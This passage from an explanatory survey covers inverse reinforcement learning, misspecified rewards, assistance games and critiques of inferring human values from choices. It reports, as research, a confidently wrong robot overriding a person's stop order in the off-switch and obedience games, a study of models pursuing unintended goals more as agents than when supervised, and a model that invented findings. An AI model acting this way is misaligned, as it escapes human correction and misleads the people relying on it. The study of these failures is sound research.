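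In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tried to predict what such agents will pursue. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Many agents trained on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never encountered, and recorded which object it reached first.

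The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Agents stayed partly attracted to their first goal's features even after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared one feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

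Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history, using ten variables to represent what the agent values. After they fitted the model to agents trained on one object, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences in preferences. The study used one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

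Because a Boltzmann-rational model fits these agents' choices, IRL would work well for inferring what they had come to pursue. But that could differ from what the researchers had rewarded.

### How badly a small error can end

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask when a value function that passes an accuracy test can still lead to disaster. They call a value function catastrophic if optimising it without limit reduces the true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and optimisation method.

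One of their examples is a railway junction where two trains are arriving. Letting both go straight on is worth 0.9, turning only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which one turns, and turning both makes them crash, which is worth 0. Suppose the system has the right values for the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1. It will crash the trains, because it gives that outcome the highest value.

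Theorem 4.1 generalises this to any finite set of outcomes, none of which people consider perfect (worth 1). If the test allows even one error, some catastrophic value function will pass it. Theorem 4.2 covers the case where people do consider some outcomes perfect. If they assign at least three different values, a catastrophic function must be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other. With 200 perfect outcomes out of 1,000, a test that allows at most 200 errors would therefore exclude every catastrophic function, though it might let through others that do serious harm.

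Theorem 5.1 shows that in continuous problems, any test that doesn't require perfection will pass some catastrophic function. The proof constructs such a function by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst outcome. Hong and colleagues used a similar construction for misspecified models of people.

A system's reward can also include everything we value but weight it differently. Suppose we value an outcome at 2a + b and the system's reward is a + 2b, where a and b are amounts of two good things whose total cannot exceed 1. We would choose a = 1, which is worth 2 to us, but the system chooses b = 1, which is worth only 1 to us. Theorem 6.1 applies to bounded problems of this kind. An outcome is efficient if nobody can increase one good thing without reducing another. If we put a low value on any efficient outcome, some system rewarded for all the same things will choose it.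 A restaurant's assistant rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such value functions exist. They expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned, but to calculate the risk they would need a probability distribution over the results of training. The work of Marklund and colleagues is more worrying because a standard method produces the harmful reward they describe whenever people judge steps by what they lead to.

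One way to reduce the danger is to optimise less. A quantiliser picks at random from the best-looking share of its options, say the top tenth, instead of taking the best. If one plan in 1,000 is disastrous but looks better than all the others, a maximiser will choose it, while this quantiliser will choose it one time in 100. However, the quantiliser usually chooses a plan that looks worse than the best one, and it offers little protection when many of the plans that look good share the same fault.

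### Modelling preferences by regret

To avoid confusing means with ends, we could change the model of how people compare. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best decisions. When actions have certain results,

regret = V*(start) − (rewards during the stretch + V*(end)),

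and the probability of preferring one stretch to another is

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of first − regret of second)).

They imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. If we add up the rewards within each clip, the first looks better, but the regret model ranks the second higher, as most people probably would.

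At the airport, waiting another day has a regret of 1.19 and flying has none. A reward that reproduced these regrets could not make waiting the best choice. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret and we have unlimited comparisons of all pairs of stretches, we can recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. This guarantee covers the environment where people made the comparisons, and using the reward in another raises the difficulties we saw with the fallen tree.

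To test the model, they taught volunteers the rewards in a delivery game and asked them to compare short clips of a van's route. After removing volunteers who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model gave the observed choices a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with the larger training sets, but the regret model did so more often when data were scarce. The advantage is modest, but the comparison was fair, since the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the standard model.

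The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than its outcome. Someone who admires a friend for buying a winning lottery ticket is judging the outcome. If the woman wrongly thought that the airport led nowhere, her comparisons would reflect that belief, and the model would infer her values incorrectly.

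### Keeping several rewards and asking

The methods so far settle on one reward. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in the paper with the lava example, keeps a probability distribution over rewards. It treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants, and assumes that she chose it because it works well in training:

P(written reward given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training).

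Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. If there was no lava in training, the written reward produces the same behaviour there however good or bad lava is, so the robot keeps its initial beliefs about lava.

Suppose the robot can gain 2 units of reward by crossing lava, and thinks that crossing is equally likely to be worth an extra 10, 0 or −10. The extra averages 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross for the gain of 2. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, so it goes round the lava. We could treat an inferred reward in the same way and trust it only in situations like those in the data. The feeding robot would then be unsure whether to move the spoon behind the patient's head, and would keep it in front. But a robot that assumed the worst about everything new would miss many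 harmless opportunities.

The robot could also ask the person what she wants instead of assuming the worst. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the simplest kind of assistance game, a robot and a person share a reward that the robot has to learn. Hadfield-Menell explained the difference from ordinary IRL in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A robot that inferred the reward behind a person's morning routine and maximised it as its own would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would have the coffee ready for the person. She also knows that the robot is watching, so she can choose actions that show it what she wants.

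Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues used a game of this kind, the off-switch game, to study when a robot should let someone stop it. The robot can act, turn itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks the action is worth 5 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 1 on average, and turning off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, proposing is worth 3 − 5e, which is still better than acting if e is below 0.4.

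The robot has a reason to ask because it is uncertain and her answer is informative. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 4.5 and asking would be worth 4.75 − 5e, where e is the probability that she answers wrongly. It would then ask only if she made fewer than one mistake in 20 answers.

### When the learner is confidently wrong

This reasoning depends on the robot's beliefs being accurate. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that an action is good and thinks that the person decides wrongly 10% of the time. If she tells it to stop, by Bayes' rule it will still be 99.1% sure that the action is good, and it will treat her order as a mistake. The robot is probably right if the 99.9% was well founded, but if that figure came from a bad prior or a wrong model of her choices, the robot will ignore the person who could have corrected it.

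More evidence can correct a moderately wrong prior, but as Filan pointed out in the interview, it cannot help if the prior left out the true reward. Hadfield-Menell thinks this usually happens because the system lacks a feature. For example, a social network can measure how long people use it, but not how much they regret it.

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this problem in the obedience game, in which a person repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take and the robot may do something else. When the robot had all the relevant features, using its own judgement gave better results than always obeying. When enough of them were missing, it could disobey in the very first round, and it never really recovered. Extra features that played no part in the reward did little harm, since the robot eventually learned to ignore them. Such features did much more harm in Tien and colleagues'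 reaching task, probably because they were correlated with the reward in that task's data.

Filan asked whether a robot could tell an irrational order from one based on something the robot cannot observe. Hadfield-Menell replied that sometimes it cannot, unless we give it further assumptions about what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with inferring preferences from behaviour alone.

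Hadfield-Menell's answer is to make deference depend on how well we have identified the relevant features. A self-driving car's task is fairly well understood, so it may be safer for the car to act than to wait for a distracted passenger. Where we are less sure of the features, he recommends simple obedience, at least for a long initial period. We can also give the robot a much wider range of possible rewards, but it will then need more information from people before it is useful. Because people have limited time to think about what they want, he suggests restricting how quickly a system changes the world according to how much information it has about their goals. He does not think that building current systems as assistance games would be enough to make advanced AI safe, because existing methods cannot keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty.

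Better tests could reveal some false confidence before anyone relies on a system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose testing a system on requirements that its designers kept out of training, as well as on new examples. Each requirement has its own situations, measure of loss and pass mark, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. They give the example of a driving model that learns by imitating people. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 situations and the model gives only a 50% probability to avoiding it, this adds about 0.000007 to the model's average logarithmic loss. An improvement of 0.001 in predicting ordinary driving would be more than a hundred times larger, so the more dangerous model would get the better average score, but it would fail a separate requirement for hazards.

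They prove how many requirements are enough to estimate how much worse a system does on new requirements than on those used in training. To estimate the average squared shortfall to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method uses about 3,500 new requirements with ten examples each. The guarantee applies only to requirements drawn from the same source, and somebody has to choose that source. If nobody thinks of what might happen behind the patient's head, the feeding robot could pass every test and still behave badly there.

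## Whether choices express human values at all

So far, we have treated an error in an inferred reward as a difference from the person's true reward, without asking whether she has one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a person has a fixed objective and that her choices reveal it, even if she makes mistakes. Building an assistant to act on the result also assumes that the objective deserves to be pursued. But a person may have no settled view about which of two lives is better. She may know that she wants some food but decline it out of politeness. Or she may want cigarettes, choose them consistently, and be worse off as a result.

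Few researchers discuss these assumptions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Two of the researchers answered the same questions about each paper.

| What the papers do | Share of papers | How often two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe human values | 79% | 75% |
| Treat human values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
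| Let preferences stand for human values | 82% | 86% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Name no group whose values the AI should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treat human values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The last figure means little, since the readers agreed on that question only about half the time. Smart and colleagues also built their sample from four influential papers on training AI with human feedback and papers that cite them. These methods are designed to learn from preferences and maximise a reward, so the high figures for preferences and utility were to be expected and may not hold for alignment research in general. But most researchers did not say what they meant by human values, or whose they had in mind, and nothing in these methods prevented them from doing so.

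### Whether there is one objective

A reward function either ranks one of any two outcomes above the other or makes them exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people's preferences often have gaps, where neither option is better but the two are not equally good. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no common scale for weighing freedom against security, in which case the two are incommensurable.

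A small bonus can distinguish a gap in her preferences from indifference. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £1,000 for moving would lead her to move. If she is as undecided as before, she was not indifferent. Suppose £1,000 is worth one unit of utility to her in other decisions, β = 1, and we could put this choice to her many times. If she chose to move half the time without the bonus, a Boltzmann-rational model would predict that she moves 73% of the time with it. If she still moved only half the time, the model could fit her choices only if the money were worth nothing to her, which her other decisions contradict.

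We can represent the gap by giving each option one number for freedom and another for security. Let staying be (9, 2), moving (1, 8), and moving with the bonus (1, 9). The bonus makes moving better, but moving still beats staying only on security.

Economists and decision theorists have a standard argument that such gaps are irrational. Someone with no preference between staying and moving with the bonus might swap moving with the bonus for staying, then swap staying for moving without the bonus. She had no objection to either swap, yet she has lost £1,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down, which doesn't require her to rank freedom against security. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

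Researchers have begun to infer several human values at once. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of human values relevant to a setting. From demonstrations and comparisons, their method learns how well each action serves each value and how much weight each person gives it. One of their two simulations models route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's. From an ordinary inferred reward, we might learn only that a driver likes a certain road, whereas this method could attribute her choice to, say, a concern for safety.

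The values in the road simulation are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that human values are the main influence on the behaviour they observe. Because their model adds up weighted scores, it ranks any two options, and it can't represent some ordinary compromises. Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. For any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and one of the other routes scores at least 5. No set of weights therefore fits a driver who wants a bit of both and takes the compromise every day.

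Spizzirri (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Specification Trap*. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that no correct weights exist. Keeping the scores separate only postpones the problem, he says, because the system must eventually act. To do so, it must weigh the scores, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person, and nobody can answer questions about every decision.

That would be a serious difficulty if every decision resembled emigration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who share Spizzirri's doubts about utility, accept that people weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they plan a trip. In such cases a single reward is a useful summary. The commuter's assistant can reasonably count a change of trains as a certain number of minutes, and leave any decision about moving abroad to her.

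Adding many narrow rewards together creates a different problem. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 5 for booking a journey well and 1 for helping with a hard decision, and maximises the total. It then has a reason to steer the user towards asking it to book journeys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant gaps in its own preferences, so that it ranks outcomes within each kind of task but never across them, though they say it remains unclear how to build this in at scale.

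Some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which people evaluate the options in several respects, weigh those judgements against each other where they can, and then decide. The weighing depends on the occasion. Suppose a woman picks the funnier of two films on weeknights and the more beautiful one at weekends. If we record her choices on equal numbers of weeknights and weekend evenings, but not which day each was made, we will infer that she is indifferent between funny and beautiful films, although she had a clear preference every time. Recording the day would solve this, but we would have to know that the day matters.

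### Whether choices reveal it

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case against reading people's aims from their choices in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", a response to the older economic principle that self-interest alone moves everyone. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his view that choice "may reflect a compromise among a variety of considerations", with personal welfare perhaps only one of them. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage that gave the essay its title, in which Sen says economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

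Sen distinguished two ways of acting for others. Suppose Ann and Beth each give £20 a month to a campaign against torture. Knowing that people are being tortured makes Ann ill, and helping them makes her feel better. Beth's feelings are much the same either way, but she thinks that torture is wrong and that she ought to help stop it. In Sen's terms, Ann acts from sympathy and Beth from commitment. Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that the difference lies in the reason for acting, not in how much better off the person expects to be, so Beth would still be acting from commitment if giving happened to cheer her up.

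An assistant that took both donations as payments for peace of mind might find a cheaper way to provide it, such as hiding news about torture. This would defeat Beth's purpose completely, and it would not give Ann what she cares about either. As Peacock points out, sympathy in Sen's sense connects her welfare with that of the prisoners themselves. If she falsely believed that they were free, she might feel just as good as if they were, but her welfare would no longer be connected with theirs.

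Inverse reinforcement learning can partly answer Sen's argument, because a reward function need not be selfish and so may still describe committed behaviour. We could give a reward for each prisoner who goes free, and an assistant with that reward would have no reason to hide the news. But we can't tell from the donations alone whether to reward the prisoners' freedom or the donor's peace of mind. Even the right reward need not measure the donor's own welfare. If Beth gives up a holiday to pay for her donations, the reward that explains her choice ranks giving above the holiday, though she may well be worse off. We would have to decide whether the assistant should do what is best for Beth or what she thinks is right.

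Social rules can also make people's choices differ from their wishes. In an example of Sen's, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the slices weigh 100 and 150 grams, she takes the smaller one. If the host adds a 200-gram slice, she takes the 150-gram one. The new slice has reversed her choice between the other two, even though she didn't take it. No reward that depends only on the size of the slice can explain this. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

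We can make her choices consistent by describing her options more fully. Taking 150 grams when it is the largest slice is then a different act from taking 150 grams and leaving a larger one. If each 50 grams is worth 1 to her and taking the largest slice subtracts 3 from her reward, her choices maximise her reward in both cases. But we could add that penalty only because we already knew about the rule. If we may add any feature we like, we can make any choices look consistent. Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which some utility function fits a record of purchases, but it does not determine which purchases to count as the same.

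An observer who only saw this guest choose between two slices would wrongly conclude that she prefers less cake. An assistant serving her at home, where no one else wants any, would then give her the smaller slice. If it applied Suleymanov's test for a mixture of two sets of preferences, it might also take the effect of the third slice as a sign that someone else was partly choosing for her.

### Whether it deserves to be pursued

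Even if we overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly what someone wants, giving it to him might not help him. The earlier smoker wanted to stop and accepted cigarettes by mistake. Another smoker might want to go on smoking and never regret it. His choices contain no mistake to correct, but we may still doubt that an assistant helps him by keeping him supplied, because the addiction produced his wish to smoke.

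Hardship can have a similar effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A woman whose family never let girls study may turn down a free course and sincerely not want it. An IRL algorithm would infer a low reward for studying, which would match her preferences. An assistant that acted on this reward might never mention a course to her again.

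A common remedy is to pursue what people would want if they knew more. This works well for some of our examples. If the commuter avoids the two-train route only because she overestimates the risk of missing the connection, her informed preference is to take it, and the assistant can tell her the true risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a decision someone thought about for longer counts as better evidence of what she wants. They hope this will also narrow down the possible accounts of how people make mistakes, which a preference for simple explanations could not do.

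Information helps much less in the case of the woman who turned down the course, because she may already know all about it. A year of study might leave her glad she went, while another year at home might make her more certain that she was right to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when preferences change in this way, the later ones need not be more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so we need another reason to favour one set over the other.

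The question is more pressing when a system can change what people prefer. Suppose a woman would now rate an evening with a novel at 6 and an evening of short videos at 4. After a month of videos, she would rate them at 3 and 9. By her present preferences, an app should suggest novels. But if the app maximises the ratings she would give each evening at the time, it should get her used to videos, because 9 is more than 6. We could learn both sets of preferences accurately from her choices and still not know which the app should serve.

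Spizzirri traces this difficulty to David Hume, who observed that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment or a whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the AI does next. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of further behavioural data will resolve the ambiguity.

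This conflates two problems. Whether someone acted on a whim or a conviction is a fact about her, and we can investigate it by changing her circumstances or asking her, within the limits already described. Hume's point applies only to the last step, inferring what anyone should do from what moves her. Spizzirri is right that more data cannot help with that step. He adds that assuming people have a utility function and estimating it, as assistance games do, is itself a normative commitment. But a doctor or a friend who wants to help someone also has to assume something about what is good for her. We need to state and defend such assumptions, but needing them doesn't mean we can learn nothing from her choices.

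Spizzirri's other concern is that the meaning of our ideals can change after we have written them down. An assistant may learn to get a user's consent, meaning her explicit approval, before it does anything important. If she later comes to trust the assistant because it has learned to win people's trust, she may approve things she would otherwise have refused. Nobody had to distinguish this kind of consent from the ordinary kind when the assistant was trained. He concludes that the danger comes from no longer revising a specification. He thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision, and he does not claim to have proved that every fixed one must fail. An IRL system can keep updating its reward as new choices come in, which partly addresses his concern. But it usually updates only the weights on features that somebody chose at the start, and new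 weights would not separate the two kinds of consent.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role instead of treating preferences as its target. They think the people it affects should agree on those norms. On this view, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants. When the person faces a choice like emigration, the assistant helps her understand her options without deciding for her. It leaves her free to change what she cares about, doesn't manipulate her, and may refuse to help her harm others.

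They argue that training with human feedback already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Developers ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, and rarely ask what they would like for themselves. Like a driving examiner's marks, the raters' answers are evidence about a standard rather than about their own desires.

The approach also changes how we should combine people's judgements. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories. If we care only about their enjoyment, we can count votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, and that people most exposed to a harm might have more say over what counts as harmful, partly because they tend to know more about it.

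This approach works well for the app that gets its user hooked on videos, which is a bad assistant whichever of her preferences we judge it by. It helps less with the woman who refused the course. Some people would say that a good assistant should encourage her to reconsider, and others that it should respect her answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious which changes in someone's values are legitimate, and they leave much of the content of the norms for society to settle. An assistant would also still have to infer a person's values in order to respect them, and it would have to learn the norms themselves from human judgements that may be biased or may not transfer to new situations.

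### What language models already know

When inverse reinforcement learning began, machines had no information about people except the behaviour they observed. Language models are trained on a great deal of what people have written about what matters to them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this could supply something that choices alone may not. Novelty and helpfulness, for example, are not simple features that we could read off a record of behaviour. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with what is already known, and to judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the person being helped was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using what language models have learned about such concepts within a more structured model of how people decide.

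A language model could also suggest features that a designer forgot, such as lava, and rules that an observer would miss, such as leaving the largest slice. It could supply many of the shared assumptions about rationality that Armstrong's imagined AI lacked even after watching all the world's video. But people also disagree in their writing, so someone would still have to decide which assumptions to use.

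We can't infer much about a particular person from general knowledge of this kind. A language model may have learned that many people dislike changing trains, but not whether this commuter does or whether she just mistrusts the connection. We can use the model to ask her, and her answer might settle in a few seconds what we couldn't learn from watching her make the same choice for years. This assumes that she knows her reason and reports it truthfully, which is reasonable for a question about trains. Language models therefore reduce our dependence on observed choices, but we still need them, particularly when people don't do what they say they want to do.

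Even a model that can predict what people want may not act on it. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled worrying years earlier that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. By 2024, a language model could predict that the owner probably cared, and her concern had become that developers do not train models to act on such predictions. They still train them on a reward learned from feedback, and a model may do what that reward favours even when it can predict that people would disapprove.

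More recent evidence is consistent with this, though it doesn't isolate the cause. Spizzirri cites a 2025 study in which leading models pursued goals their developers did not intend far more often when they could act as agents than in supervised evaluations. A model presumably has the same information about what people want in both settings, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bou and colleagues' grant-writing model, which invented findings, is a clearer case, since almost any language model could state that scientists should not do this.

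Developers do have ways to use a model's knowledge in its training. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. Smart and colleagues found that some of the papers they read used language models in place of human raters. If a rating model has learned what people care about, some of that knowledge will reach the system trained on its ratings. But that system learns to produce whatever is rated highly, so optimising it can exploit errors in the ratings, as the feeding robot exploited errors in its learned reward. Smart and colleagues also worry that replacing human raters leaves people fewer ways to contest the values a model learns. Someone the rating model had misjudged would have no obvious point in the process at which to correct the mistake.
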